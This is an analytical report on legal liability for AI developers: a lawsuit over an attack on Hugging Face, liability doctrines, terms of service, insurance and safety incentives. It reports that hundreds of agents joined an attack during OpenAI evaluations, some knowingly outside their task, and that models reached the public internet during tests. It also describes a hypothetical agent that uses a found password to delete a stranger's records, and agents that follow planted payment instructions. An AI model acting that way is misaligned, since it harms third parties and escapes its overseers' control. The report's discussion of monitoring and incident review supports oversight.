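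The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, remove the danger and give up profits. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation of the competition law, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. Eighty incidents would cost OpenAI $200,000, but if a court counted a misleading statement once for each of a million users, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. The state has not asked for damages for Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim.

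OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). This may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a poor defence because courts can find a whole industry careless. If every laboratory knew about the problem, OpenAI will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Pusateri also cited stronger safeguards, published reports and cooperation with the attorney general (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta disputes that OpenAI cooperated and alleges that it answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents.

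### When a released agent harms a stranger

Suppose a florist in Denver buys an AI agent in 2027 and asks it to compare other shops' prices for wedding flowers. A rival's website blocks automated visitors. The agent finds an exposed password, logs in and accidentally deletes the rival's order records. The rival spends $40,000 recovering them.

The rival is a stranger to the agent's developer, as Hugging Face was to OpenAI, but here the developer has sold a product. The rival can claim that the design was defective because it let the agent use a password it happened to find. The rival can easily describe a safer design, in which the agent stops and asks the florist first. The developer's terms of sale should not bind the rival, who never accepted them. The rival still has to persuade the court that software is a product and that the deleted records were property.

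Existing suits show the same difference. The woman who had a court block her alleged stalker's ChatGPT account claims design defect, failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Her complaint concerns a released product's effect on someone other than its user. Florida's suit over ChatGPT claims public nuisance, strict liability and negligence, as PPC Land (2026) reported.

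The table compares the two cases, assuming for the EU rows that the events took place there after the laws had begun to apply.

| Claim or duty | Unreleased model attacks a company | Released agent deletes a company's records |
|---|---|---|
| CRA | No duties for the model itself | Security duties if the customer installs the agent, but no compensation |
| PLD | No, because the victim is a company | No, for the same reason |
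| US strict liability | Very unlikely without a sale or other distribution | Possible if the court accepts that the agent is a product and the records are property |
| Negligence | Possible, subject to the economic loss rule | Possible against the developer and perhaps the customer |
| California computer access law | Only if the company had the required knowledge | Only if the developer or customer had it |
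| Public nuisance | Possible if the danger is widespread | Unlikely for a single accident |

In Europe, the model's release would matter much more to a private victim whose personal files the agent had erased, because the PLD would then clearly apply.

### Strict liability for dangerous activities

US courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, whether or not anyone has sold a product. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed treating the training and deployment of advanced AI the same way. Under the later Restatement volume on physical harm, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

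The condition about reasonable care is the hardest to apply to the July attack. OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This finding and the lack of monitoring suggest that reasonable care might have prevented the attack. But if the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, up to seven would still have taken part. This estimate is rough because the agents influenced one another, but it shows that a small risk per agent can remain serious when a company runs thousands of them.

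The law would also need to define the activity narrowly, because running an office assistant is common and usually harmless. It could cover running large numbers of agents with hacking skills and reduced safeguards, which is uncommon and closer to blasting. Legislators would also have to extend the Restatement's rule, which concerns physical harm, to cover damage to data and the cost of responding to an attack. Otherwise, Hugging Face might win on the standard of care and still recover little.

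The main benefit would be that victims would not have to prove carelessness using records that only the developer holds. The main objection is that developers might do fewer safety tests. OpenAI ran these evaluations partly to decide which safeguards its released models needed, and a company that never looks for dangerous abilities will not know to guard against them. Limiting the rule to harm outside the test environment would reduce this problem, because tests that stayed contained would not create liability.

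### Liability of those who run agents

Another approach is to make whoever runs an agent liable for its actions, much as employers are liable for the actions of their employees. But an employer can sometimes escape liability when an employee goes far beyond the job. A law on agents would have to leave out this exception, because some agents in the July attack recognised that they were outside their task, and the exception would excuse the operator in the cases that matter most to third parties.

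The rule would be simple to apply to the July attack because OpenAI both developed and ran the agents. It would be less fair to the florist, who could not have examined the model and might be unable to pay. The developer would be better able to prevent the harm, unless the florist had switched off a safeguard.

Testing companies fall between these cases. In a separate notice, OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during evaluations run by outside partners, and attributed this to the test configurations and the models' growing abilities. If such a test harmed a stranger, it would make sense to let the victim claim from either company and leave the two companies to divide the cost. The bill that Hawley and Murphy announced after the attack also covers both developers and operators.

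### Duties covering internal use

Liability rules provide compensation only after the damage, and they can't secure it if the loss is larger than the company can pay. Lawmakers could instead extend safety duties to models that a company uses or tests internally. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. That exemption made more sense when an unfinished program could do little harm outside the laboratory.

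According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log AI misbehaviour systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review the investigation. The July inquiry shows why these measures might need legal force. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days at the company's invitation, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They praised OpenAI's cooperation, but another company could refuse to let investigators in.

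A law could also set minimum rules for the tests themselves. OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in tests of models that can use tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If a law required something similar, a victim could use a breach as evidence of negligence, even if the model was never for sale. The threshold for applying the law would have to depend on a model's abilities and access to tools, because a threshold based on sales or user numbers would exclude unreleased models.

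Such rules would work only if the information reached people who could stop a test. Some OpenAI employees had seen the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the security incident on 5 July did not know it existed. Their team rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the board, and the evaluations resumed.

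## Disclaimers, liability caps, insurance and changes in how products are supplied

An AI developer can reduce what it may have to pay without making its model safer. It can limit customers' claims by contract, buy insurance, or supply the product in a way that carries fewer legal duties. Limiting claims by contract is the most common response, because every major developer already has standard terms.

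### What the providers' terms contain

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) analysed the terms that six AI services offered European consumers in November 2025. All six providers disclaimed promises about quality and made users solely responsible for ensuring that the model's output met the rules, but none explained how users could control that output. Pandit and colleagues object that output also depends on the provider's model and hidden instructions, so a user may be unable to prevent forbidden output. This is a strong objection to holding users responsible for output they did not intend, but it is weaker when a user deliberately asks for something illegal.

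The terms differ by region and type of customer. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individuals outside Europe, and its *Europe Terms of Use* cover those in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also have a European counterpart, while its *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to companies that build on its models. The consumer *Terms of Service* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, cover its chatbot Grok.

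The table compares them. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, usually from a third party's claim. The entry for OpenAI's business customers is based on a May 2025 agreement that OpenAI has since replaced. The current version keeps the arbitration clause and the cap, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The cap for Grok comes from ConductAtlas's copy of the terms dated 12 October 2026.

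| Terms | Promises about the service | Cap on the provider's liability | Indemnities | Disputes | Examples of restricted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals outside Europe | None ("as is") | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Business users cover OpenAI | Arbitration, no class actions | Using output about a person for credit, hiring or medical decisions |
| OpenAI, European consumers | Reasonable skill and care | No fixed amount | None from consumers | Local courts | The same decisions about people |
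| Anthropic, individuals outside Europe | None ("as is") | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Users cover Anthropic | San Francisco courts | Relying on output to trade securities |
| Anthropic, European consumers | None beyond legal rights | Six months' fees or €100, whichever is greater; no cap for death or injury caused by its negligence | None in the liability clauses | Irish or local courts | Any business use |
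| SpaceXSI, consumers | None ("as is") | Amount paid or $100, whichever is greater | Users cover SpaceXSI | Texas courts, no class actions | Illegal, harmful or abusive activity |
| OpenAI, businesses | Service matches its documentation | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | OpenAI covers intellectual property claims; customers cover claims about their own apps | Arbitration | Bypassing safety measures |
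| Anthropic, businesses | None ("as is") | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities | Anthropic covers intellectual property claims; customers cover claims about their inputs or prohibited use | Arbitration in Dublin or San Francisco | Breaking its usage policy |

For someone paying $20 a month, the liability cap would be $240 under OpenAI's terms outside Europe and $120 under Anthropic's. Google's cap for individuals is $200, according to an automated summary by ConductAtlas.

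The newest clauses concern agents. SpaceXSI disclaims all liability for an agent's actions as far as the law allows, even when the agent deals with a user's bank. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for what an agent does and buys on their behalf, and require them to set limits and monitor their accounts. If an agent follows a planted message and sends money to a criminal, such terms place the loss on the user unless the law overrides them.

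### What the terms achieve in Europe

Article 15 of the PLD bars contracts and national law from limiting or excluding a company's liability to an injured person. If a defective AI agent that controls heating causes €30,000 of damage to a subscriber's home, a €100 liability cap in the contract does not reduce the claim.

A cap may still discourage people from claiming. Anthropic's European cap excludes any liability that the law does not let it limit, which should include liability under the PLD. But the only injuries the terms mention are those caused by the company's negligence, and the PLD does not require negligence. A customer who reads the clause without knowing the directive might conclude that €100 is the most they can get.

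The terms matter more for losses the PLD does not cover, such as a tax penalty caused by a wrong answer. Two EU consumer laws restrict them. One is a 1993 directive, under which a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties. Pandit and colleagues argue that current AI terms are potentially unfair under this test, though only a court can decide whether a particular clause is unfair. Their general description also doesn't fit OpenAI's European terms well, because the company promises consumers reasonable skill and care.

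A 2019 EU directive entitles consumers to digital services of the quality they can reasonably expect. A provider can supply a lower quality only if it points out the specific shortcoming and the consumer separately agrees to it, so a general "as is" clause is not enough. The main remedies are a corrected service, a lower price or an end to the contract. National law determines whether the consumer can also recover losses the service caused, such as a tax penalty.

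Business customers have less protection. Suppose an architect in Lyon uses a personal ChatGPT account for work, and an agent deletes a client's drawings. OpenAI's addendum for business use restores the cap of $100 or 12 months' fees and requires the architect to sue in San Francisco. The PLD doesn't cover the loss, because it excludes data used for work. National law might protect the architect, since some countries also review standard terms between businesses.

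No contract term limits the duties under the CRA. An authority could fine a manufacturer for insecure default settings even if every customer had accepted the product "as is".

### What the terms achieve in the United States

American sales law gives sellers more freedom. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller can disclaim the implied promise that goods are of ordinary quality, but a written disclaimer must be conspicuous, which is why these clauses often appear in capital letters. Courts generally enforce similar terms for services.

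Courts are much less willing to enforce disclaimers and liability caps against people who suffer physical injury. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), a woman was hurt when the steering failed in a new car her husband had bought. The contract limited the buyer's remedy to replacement parts, but New Jersey's highest court refused to enforce it. The Restatement (Third) now applies the same rule to product liability claims for injury from new products. A California statute voids contracts excusing a party's own fraud or wilful injury, and in 2025 the state's highest court applied it to damages caps as well as complete exclusions.

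A $100 cap is therefore unlikely to limit what the families suing OpenAI can recover for a death, but it could prevent a user whose agent spent $5,000 on unwanted purchases from recovering more than $100.

Procedural rules may protect developers more than liability caps do. OpenAI's users outside Europe agree to private arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account, and they give up class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court upheld a similar waiver in a dispute over about $30 in sales tax. Someone with a large loss can still go to arbitration, but few people would do so over $80. If one law firm brings 25 or more similar claims within 90 days, OpenAI's terms group them into batches of up to 50, so ten thousand users with the same complaint could need 200 proceedings.

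These clauses do not always bind the people who sue over chatbots. Minors can usually cancel their contracts, and a parent suing over their own loss may never have accepted the terms. Attorneys general also bring cases on behalf of the public, so a customer's promise to arbitrate does not bind them.

The AI LEAD Act would go further than current law by restricting terms that waive rights under the bill or unreasonably limit liability for harm. A $100 cap on a $50,000 loss would be hard to defend as reasonable, but a cap negotiated by two large companies might survive. The restriction would need very clear wording to cover arbitration clauses, because in *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012) the Supreme Court enforced one despite a federal statute that banned waivers of consumers' rights.

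### Claims by strangers

A contract does not bind people who never agreed to it, but a developer that has to pay one of them may use an indemnity to recover the money from its customer.

Suppose a user outside Europe asks an agent to tidy a shared folder, and the agent deletes a neighbour's business records. The neighbour wins $40,000 from the developer. Anthropic's consumer terms require users to cover claims arising from an agent's actions, and make no exception for claims caused by a defect in the agent. On a literal reading, the user could owe the developer $40,000, while the developer's own liability to the user might be limited to $100.

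A court might well refuse to enforce this clause against a consumer. California judges read general indemnities narrowly when a company wants others to pay for its own active negligence, and they can strike out unfairly one-sided terms. Most users also could not pay, so the clause may be more useful in bargaining than for recovering money.

### Disclaimers, warnings and intended use

"We are not liable for errors" is a disclaimer, which affects who pays after an accident but does not prevent one. "A stranger's email can make this agent delete your files" is a warning, because a user who reads it can switch off deletion. "For drafting replies only" is a statement of intended use, which affects how much safety people may expect and from which risks.

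Providers often put all three in the same document, which few people read. Anthropic requires its business customers to tell their own users to check factual claims in the model's output. This warning may reach people who never see Anthropic's terms, but it covers only factual errors and would not alert anyone that an agent might take a harmful action.

A narrow statement of intended use is persuasive only if it matches how the company sells the product and how people use it. OpenAI states that its services are not intended to diagnose or treat any health condition. Under the same document, clinicians may consult ChatGPT for Healthcare when making decisions about patients, provided they verify the information and use their own judgment. In January 2026, OpenAI said that more than 230 million people asked ChatGPT about health and wellness every week.

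Under the PLD, a court must consider reasonably foreseeable use, and a company cannot make a common use unforeseeable by prohibiting it. Such a prohibition may be more effective under EU medical device law, because whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its manufacturer gives it, including in advertising. Small print therefore cannot override a campaign that promotes the software for diagnosis.

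A developer can strengthen a statement of intended use by building the limit into the product. If an agent is meant only to draft replies, the developer can leave out the tool that sends them.

**When a warning is enough.** A warning can be enough for a danger that remains after reasonable design work, if users can act on the warning. No developer can build a translation app that never makes a mistake, so it makes sense to warn users to have a pharmacist check a translated medicine label. That reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that permanently deletes files, because the developer could reduce the danger by keeping deleted files for 30 days.

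In the US, a clear warning may not protect a manufacturer from liability if a safer design was available. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a slightly larger wheel, and the tyre exploded. The label warned against this and pictured a worker thrown into the air. The Texas Supreme Court still upheld the verdict against the manufacturer, because competitors already used a safer design that could have prevented the explosion. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it relied on a notice while its competitors required approval before payments.

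The Restatement (Second) was more favorable to manufacturers. Under one of its comments, a seller could assume that people would read and follow an adequate warning, and a product that was safe if they followed the warning was not defective. The Restatement (Third) abandoned that approach, but a developer may still try the argument in states that have not adopted the newer rule.

Timing also matters, because a message that names the folder just before an agent deletes 4,000 photographs gives the user a chance to stop the deletion, unlike a sentence in the terms the user accepted eight months earlier. The message is part of the design too, since the agent has to pause until the user responds.

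### Passing the risk to business customers

Developers already use contracts to pass risk to the companies that build on their models. Suppose a firm with three employees pays $6,000 a year for a model and sells an app built on it. The app injures someone, largely because of a defect in the model, and the victim wins $300,000.

If the victim collects from the small firm, a cap of 12 months' fees would limit what the firm could recover from the developer to $6,000, or 2% of the award. Anthropic's cap expressly covers strict product liability. If the victim collects from the developer instead, what the firm owes depends on the indemnity. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI could require a customer to cover third-party claims related to the customer's app, and the cap did not apply, so the firm could owe the full $300,000. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower. A customer that had followed the rules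 would owe nothing under it unless the claim related to data that the customer or its users had supplied.

In the EU, contract terms between companies affect only how those companies divide the loss. If a small firm has agreed to indemnify a developer and then goes bankrupt, the indemnity is worth little. The Product Liability Directive's protection for small software suppliers does not help a firm that buys a component rather than supplying one.

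SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses also require customers to impose terms on their own users that protect SpaceXSI at least as much as its contract with them does. A small European app maker might therefore copy a liability cap into its own terms, although the cap would have no effect on a PLD claim.

Some contracts reward safer behaviour. OpenAI indemnifies many business customers against intellectual property claims over the model's output, but not if they switched off or ignored relevant filters or safety features. An indemnity for injury claims could carry a similar condition, but neither OpenAI's 2025 agreement nor Anthropic's current business terms offer customers one.

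### Changing how the product reaches users

**Moving from an app to a browser** could take a chatbot outside the CRA, which generally covers software that users install, but it would not avoid the PLD. There is no clear example of a developer doing this to avoid liability. The commercial trend is toward installed software, because agents are more useful when they can reach a user's files and programs. Anthropic's website, for instance, offers a downloadable app, a coding agent and an extension for the Chrome browser.

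**Releasing model weights for free** can strengthen a developer's defence against claims over later defects, and a genuinely non-commercial release might avoid the CRA and the PLD altogether. Companies have released many open-weight models mainly to attract users and outside developers, so these releases are not evidence that companies are trying to avoid liability.

Companies have already **withheld products from the EU**, though they gave reasons other than product liability. In 2024, Apple delayed several AI features there, citing competition rules. Meta held back a model that could process images as well as text after a dispute about training on Europeans' data, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Its licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, does not allow people and companies based in the EU to use the image-processing versions of the models directly, but lets them use products that others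 have built with those models.

The same method could reduce liability under the PLD. A developer could disable payments in Europe and keep the rest of its agent available, which would also spare European users the risks of that feature. A licence restriction is less reliable than a disabled feature. If an American company built a model whose licence excluded Europe into an app and sold the app in France, the model's developer could argue that it had never agreed to supply Europe, but a court might still ask whether it had consented to the model's use in that app.

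**Keeping fewer records** is already an option for some business customers. SpaceXSI normally deletes their inputs and outputs within 30 days. With its "zero data retention" service, it deletes them within an hour and cannot produce them later, even under a subpoena. The customer alone is responsible for keeping any copies it may need.

Deleting records protects privacy, and a hospital may have good reasons to insist on it. But deletion can remove the best evidence of what an agent read before it caused harm. Missing records may also hurt the developer, which could no longer prove that its agent behaved properly.

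US companies must preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. In 2025, a federal judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements. Those customers' conversations were therefore still unavailable as evidence.

A contract can also restrict the reporting of accidents. Pandit and colleagues found that Mistral, a French developer, prohibited customers from reporting serious incidents to an authority unless AI law required them to. The clause did not distinguish companies from consumers. Enforcing it against a consumer who wanted to report a dangerous chatbot would be hard to justify.

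### How insurers treat AI risk

Insurance covers a developer's liability without taking away the victim's claim, and it can make payment more certain. AI is difficult to insure because many failures may happen at once.

Suppose an agent makes a $20,000 mistake once in every 100,000 tasks. A customer that runs 500,000 tasks a year should expect about five mistakes, costing $100,000 in total. If an insurer covers 1,000 such customers and their mistakes are independent, it can expect to pay about $100 million a year and set its premiums accordingly. But if one faulty update costs each customer $1 million on the same day, the insurer owes $1 billion.

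Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer WR Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, extending to almost any use of AI, for several types of professional and management cover. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies excluding AI liabilities, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at the time. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a very large loss at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

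If a small business's booking assistant harms a customer and the customer sues, the business's insurer may rely on an exclusion and refuse to pay. The business may then have to bear any loss above a year's fees, because its contract with the model's developer limits recovery to that amount.

The largest developers also struggle to buy enough cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million was far below the potential cost of the claims against OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims, which would amount to self-insurance.

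Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI, and some attach safety conditions. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models after examining how they were built and tested. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla assesses a model before it is insured, and the policy covers certain losses if the model later performs worse than expected. For example, the policy might pay if a chatbot's rate of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%, but it might not cover a harmful answer if the rate had stayed at 95%.

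The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched publicly in July 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with a security and safety standard and independent audits. This gives a developer a financial reason to fix problems before an accident, especially if a better audit result lowers its premium. How well this works depends on whether the audit tests for the dangers that cause the largest losses. An insurer would also need to repeat the audit when the developer replaces the model, because the old results may be a poor guide to how the new model responds to planted instructions.

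## Whether liability leads developers to safer design

A developer whose AI agent keeps harming people can redesign the agent or find a cheaper way to reduce liability payouts. In the simplest economic model, a company adopts a safeguard when the safeguard costs less than the payouts it avoids.

### When a safeguard pays for itself

Suppose an agent causes ten harms a year, each costing someone €2 million, for a total of €20 million. A safeguard that costs €8 million a year would prevent 75% of the harm, or €15 million. Society would gain a net €7 million a year from it.

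The developer compares the safeguard's €8 million cost with its savings, which depend on what share of their losses victims recover. If they recover 20%, the developer pays €4 million a year. The safeguard would reduce that by only €3 million, so a developer that cared only about cost would not adopt it. The same developer would adopt a disclaimer that prevented no harm but halved the payouts, because it would save €2 million and cost €0.5 million in legal work.

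If disclaimers are void and victims recover 60% of their losses, the developer would pay €12 million a year without the safeguard. Adopting it saves the developer €9 million, more than its €8 million cost, so the developer adopts it. Because the safeguard prevents €15 million in losses, it breaks even at a recovery rate of 8/15, or about 53%.

| Share of losses recovered | Is there a valid disclaimer? | Payouts without the safeguard | Saving from the safeguard | Does the developer adopt it? |
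|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | €4 million | €3 million | No |
| 20%, halved to 10% | Yes | €2 million | €1.5 million | No |
| 60% | No | €12 million | €9 million | Yes |
| 60%, halved to 30% | Yes | €6 million | €4.5 million | No |

In the last row, the disclaimer halves payouts, so even if every victim would otherwise recover everything, the recovery rate cannot exceed 50%. Because that is below the threshold, a legislature in this example that made it easier to sue but left the disclaimer valid would get victims more money without changing the agent's design.

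Under current law, the model implies that liability will affect design most where people suffer physical injury, because the PLD voids disclaimers for such claims and US courts rarely enforce them. It implies a much smaller effect where an agent costs a business customer money, because courts usually enforce liability caps in those cases.

A recovery rate of 53% is also harder to reach than it sounds. If half of the victims sue, 80% of those win or settle, and the winners recover 90% of their losses, the overall rate is only 36%. Rules on evidence help determine how many victims sue and win, so they affect design as well as compensation.

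Legal fees, fines and lost customers also give the developer a financial reason to adopt the safeguard. At a recovery rate of 40%, the developer pays victims €8 million. If it also spends 50 cents on lawyers for every euro it pays out, its total cost is €12 million and the safeguard is worthwhile. At a recovery rate of 20%, the safeguard falls €5 million short of paying for itself. A one-in-three chance each year of a €15 million fine under the CRA would close that gap if the safeguard removed the risk.

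### Uncertain standards

The calculation so far assumes strict liability, under which the developer still pays for harms the safeguard fails to prevent. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care pays nothing. If courts accepted the safeguard as reasonable care, the developer would avoid all its payouts, and the threshold would fall to 8/20, or 40%.

That advantage disappears if nobody knows what courts will require. Suppose the developer thinks it has a 50% chance of winning even without the safeguard. The safeguard then saves it half as much in expected payouts, and the threshold rises to 80%. A developer could easily believe this about prompt injection, because specialists disagree about which defences are adequate.

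One proposed remedy is to tell companies in advance what they must do to avoid liability. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes protecting developers who join a system of private oversight from tort claims over users' misuse of their models. Developers would have a reason to join if membership cost less than the claims it avoided. The effect on safety would depend on the private body's standard, as with the safe harbours that legislators have proposed.

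### Benefits that go to someone else

A developer may also pay for a safeguard that mostly benefits other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of sexual images made with an AI system without the consent of the person shown. The harm falls on the victims, who may never have been the developer's customers. Such harms are often hard to trace to their source, which lowers the recovery rate further.

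The same problem arises between companies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one model developer supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each business over the fee. The businesses also set their own safety spending before they compete for customers. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, while the developer may spend too little because it does not receive the full value of its investment.

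Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that the businesses pay for all €20 million of harm, and the model's developer could prevent €15 million of it by spending €8 million. If bargaining lets the developer raise its fees by half of what the businesses save, it earns an extra €7.5 million and loses €500,000 on the safeguard.

In Tsoy's model, making the developer liable can raise or lower its spending on safety, and the developer may pass the cost on through its fees. A legal minimum level of safety raises spending more reliably, but a strict minimum reduces profits and could drive the developer out of the market. The model covers frequent, fairly minor errors that more training data can reduce, so these results do not extend to disasters.

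In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that competition gives AI companies a good reason to fix faults that annoy or harm their own customers. A company that stopped its models inventing facts would win business from its rivals. It would gain little commercially from research into rare catastrophes, partly because competitors can use the results without paying for them. If Trout is right, liability adds more incentive to prevent harm to people who aren't customers than to fix the mistakes the public mostly hears about.

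### Limited assets and very large harms

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if its assets are too small to cover the damages it might owe.

Suppose a start-up with €30 million in assets sells an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing €1 billion in damage. A safeguard costing €1 million a year would halve that chance, reducing expected damage by €5 million a year. But the start-up can lose only €30 million, so the safeguard reduces its own expected loss by 0.5% of €30 million, or €150,000 a year. Even if every victim would sue and win, the start-up has no financial reason to adopt a safeguard that would save society five times what it costs.

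*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI legal services, which often come from young companies with little money. Many of these companies also limit their liability by contract, and even a client who defeats that limit may find that the company cannot pay.

The maker of Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. A sale at that price would not cover the debts, and people with unresolved injury claims generally rank behind secured lenders in a US bankruptcy.

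The case is weaker evidence that liability ended the business, because Character.AI might have failed even without any lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's account emphasizes the cost of development.

Whether the largest developers could pay for a disaster depends on its size. Trout tested whether AI companies could pay an unexpected $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Smaller start-ups probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to persuade investors to supply the money. Trout used figures from mid-2025, and the leading start-ups are far richer now, so the test probably understates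 what they could pay. It is still little evidence of whether any company could pay for a disaster that cost hundreds of billions.

A company with limited assets may still take care. If it is nearly bankrupt, the money it spends on safety would otherwise go to its creditors, so safety is in a sense cheaper for it. Trout notes that this effect is weak for rare disasters. Trout also cites studies of environmental accidents, which found strong evidence that companies with few assets take less care and that compulsory insurance can help.

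Trout would require AI developers to insure against catastrophes, because an insurer that had to pay for them would charge careless companies more. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in that conclusion. But Trout also rejects the simplest argument for it, that companies take less care when their assets limit how much they can lose. Trout doubts that the heads of AI companies would behave much differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash, and thinks competition for market share influences them more.

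*Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an article in Noema, proposes punitive damages, which a court adds to ordinary compensation. It argues that once a harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care whether it gets larger. Punitive damages could help if courts imposed them after a small accident that could easily have been a disaster, while the company could still pay. But it is hard to prove how likely the disaster was, and a judge might reasonably hesitate to punish a company for something that did not happen.

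### Does product liability reduce accidents?

Under the model, liability should make products safer if victims recover enough. Whether it has done so in practice is disputed. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argued that product liability is often not worth its cost for widely sold products. Customers avoid products that hurt people and regulators set safety standards, so liability can add only the safety that they fail to produce. Liability is also expensive, because for every dollar that victims receive, the two sides together spend on average more than a dollar on legal expenses.

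Polinsky and Shavell relied mainly on studies of three products for which US liability grew sharply.

| Product | Growth in liability | What happened to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | Makers' costs for claims and legal defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | The fatal accident rate kept falling, but more slowly than before |
| Cars | Lawsuits over crash safety increased between 1950 and 1988 | No detectable effect on deaths |
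| Vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | Lawsuits rose from an average of 2 a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987 | The vaccine did not change |

These are comparisons over time, and much else changed during the same years. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that the literature is small and open to criticism, and that market forces and regulation may be unusually strong for these three products.

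Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that the evidence was far too thin to justify abolishing a body of law. Two earlier reviews of the same studies had concluded only that the effect was unknown. Aircraft and vaccines are also poor guides to other products, because an aircraft maker must prevent crashes to have a working product and biology leaves a vaccine maker few alternative designs. The paper cites a 1983 study in which executives of large companies said that liability influenced their design decisions more than regulation or reputation did. The same executives often could not tell what the courts wanted them to change, which supports the point about uncertain standards.

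Both sides cite John Graham's research on five car safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, which could rupture and catch fire in a crash. Polinsky and Shavell stress his finding that liability was not necessary for any of the improvements, because other pressures would eventually have produced them. Goldberg and Zipursky stress that liability contributed to most of them and sometimes made them happen sooner. These findings are compatible, and the timing matters because people can be hurt while a hazard remains unfixed.

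Goldberg and Zipursky also object that Polinsky and Shavell treat markets, regulators and courts as separate forces. A lawsuit can uncover documents that make the news, and the coverage then drives away customers and brings in regulators. Without lawsuits, pressure from markets and regulators might be weaker. They add that someone wrongfully injured by a defective product should be able to hold the manufacturer to account, whatever the effect on accident rates.

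The case against liability is weaker for AI than for aircraft. It depends on strong regulation, but the United States has no AI regulator comparable to its aviation authority, and the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems. Market pressure for safety is mixed. Chatbots are widely used and heavily reported on, but a parent choosing one cannot easily compare how different models respond to a suicidal teenager. AI developers can also change their products faster than carmakers can. An approval step added to a hosted agent can reach every user within a day, so any effect of liability should appear sooner.

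Polinsky and Shavell accept that the case for liability is stronger when a company harms strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, because strangers cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere. By that reasoning, liability is most useful in cases like the attack on Hugging Face.

Their figure for legal costs may be more troubling for AI, because a claim over a chatbot can require experts on the model and on the victim's mental state, and access to internal test results. If such cases cost more than the average product claim, an even smaller share of the money will reach victims.

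### Effects on innovation and supply

Liability might also change which products companies develop. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared liability costs with research spending and new products among American manufacturers. Low to moderate liability costs were associated with more product innovation, and very high costs with less. Average liability costs raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%, for example from 2% to 2.3%.

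The result supports the idea that moderate liability encourages companies to redesign their products, particularly since the effect was greater for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes. But more spending on research does not necessarily make products safer. An AI developer could respond to liability by doing more research on training models to refuse anything controversial, which would help few victims.

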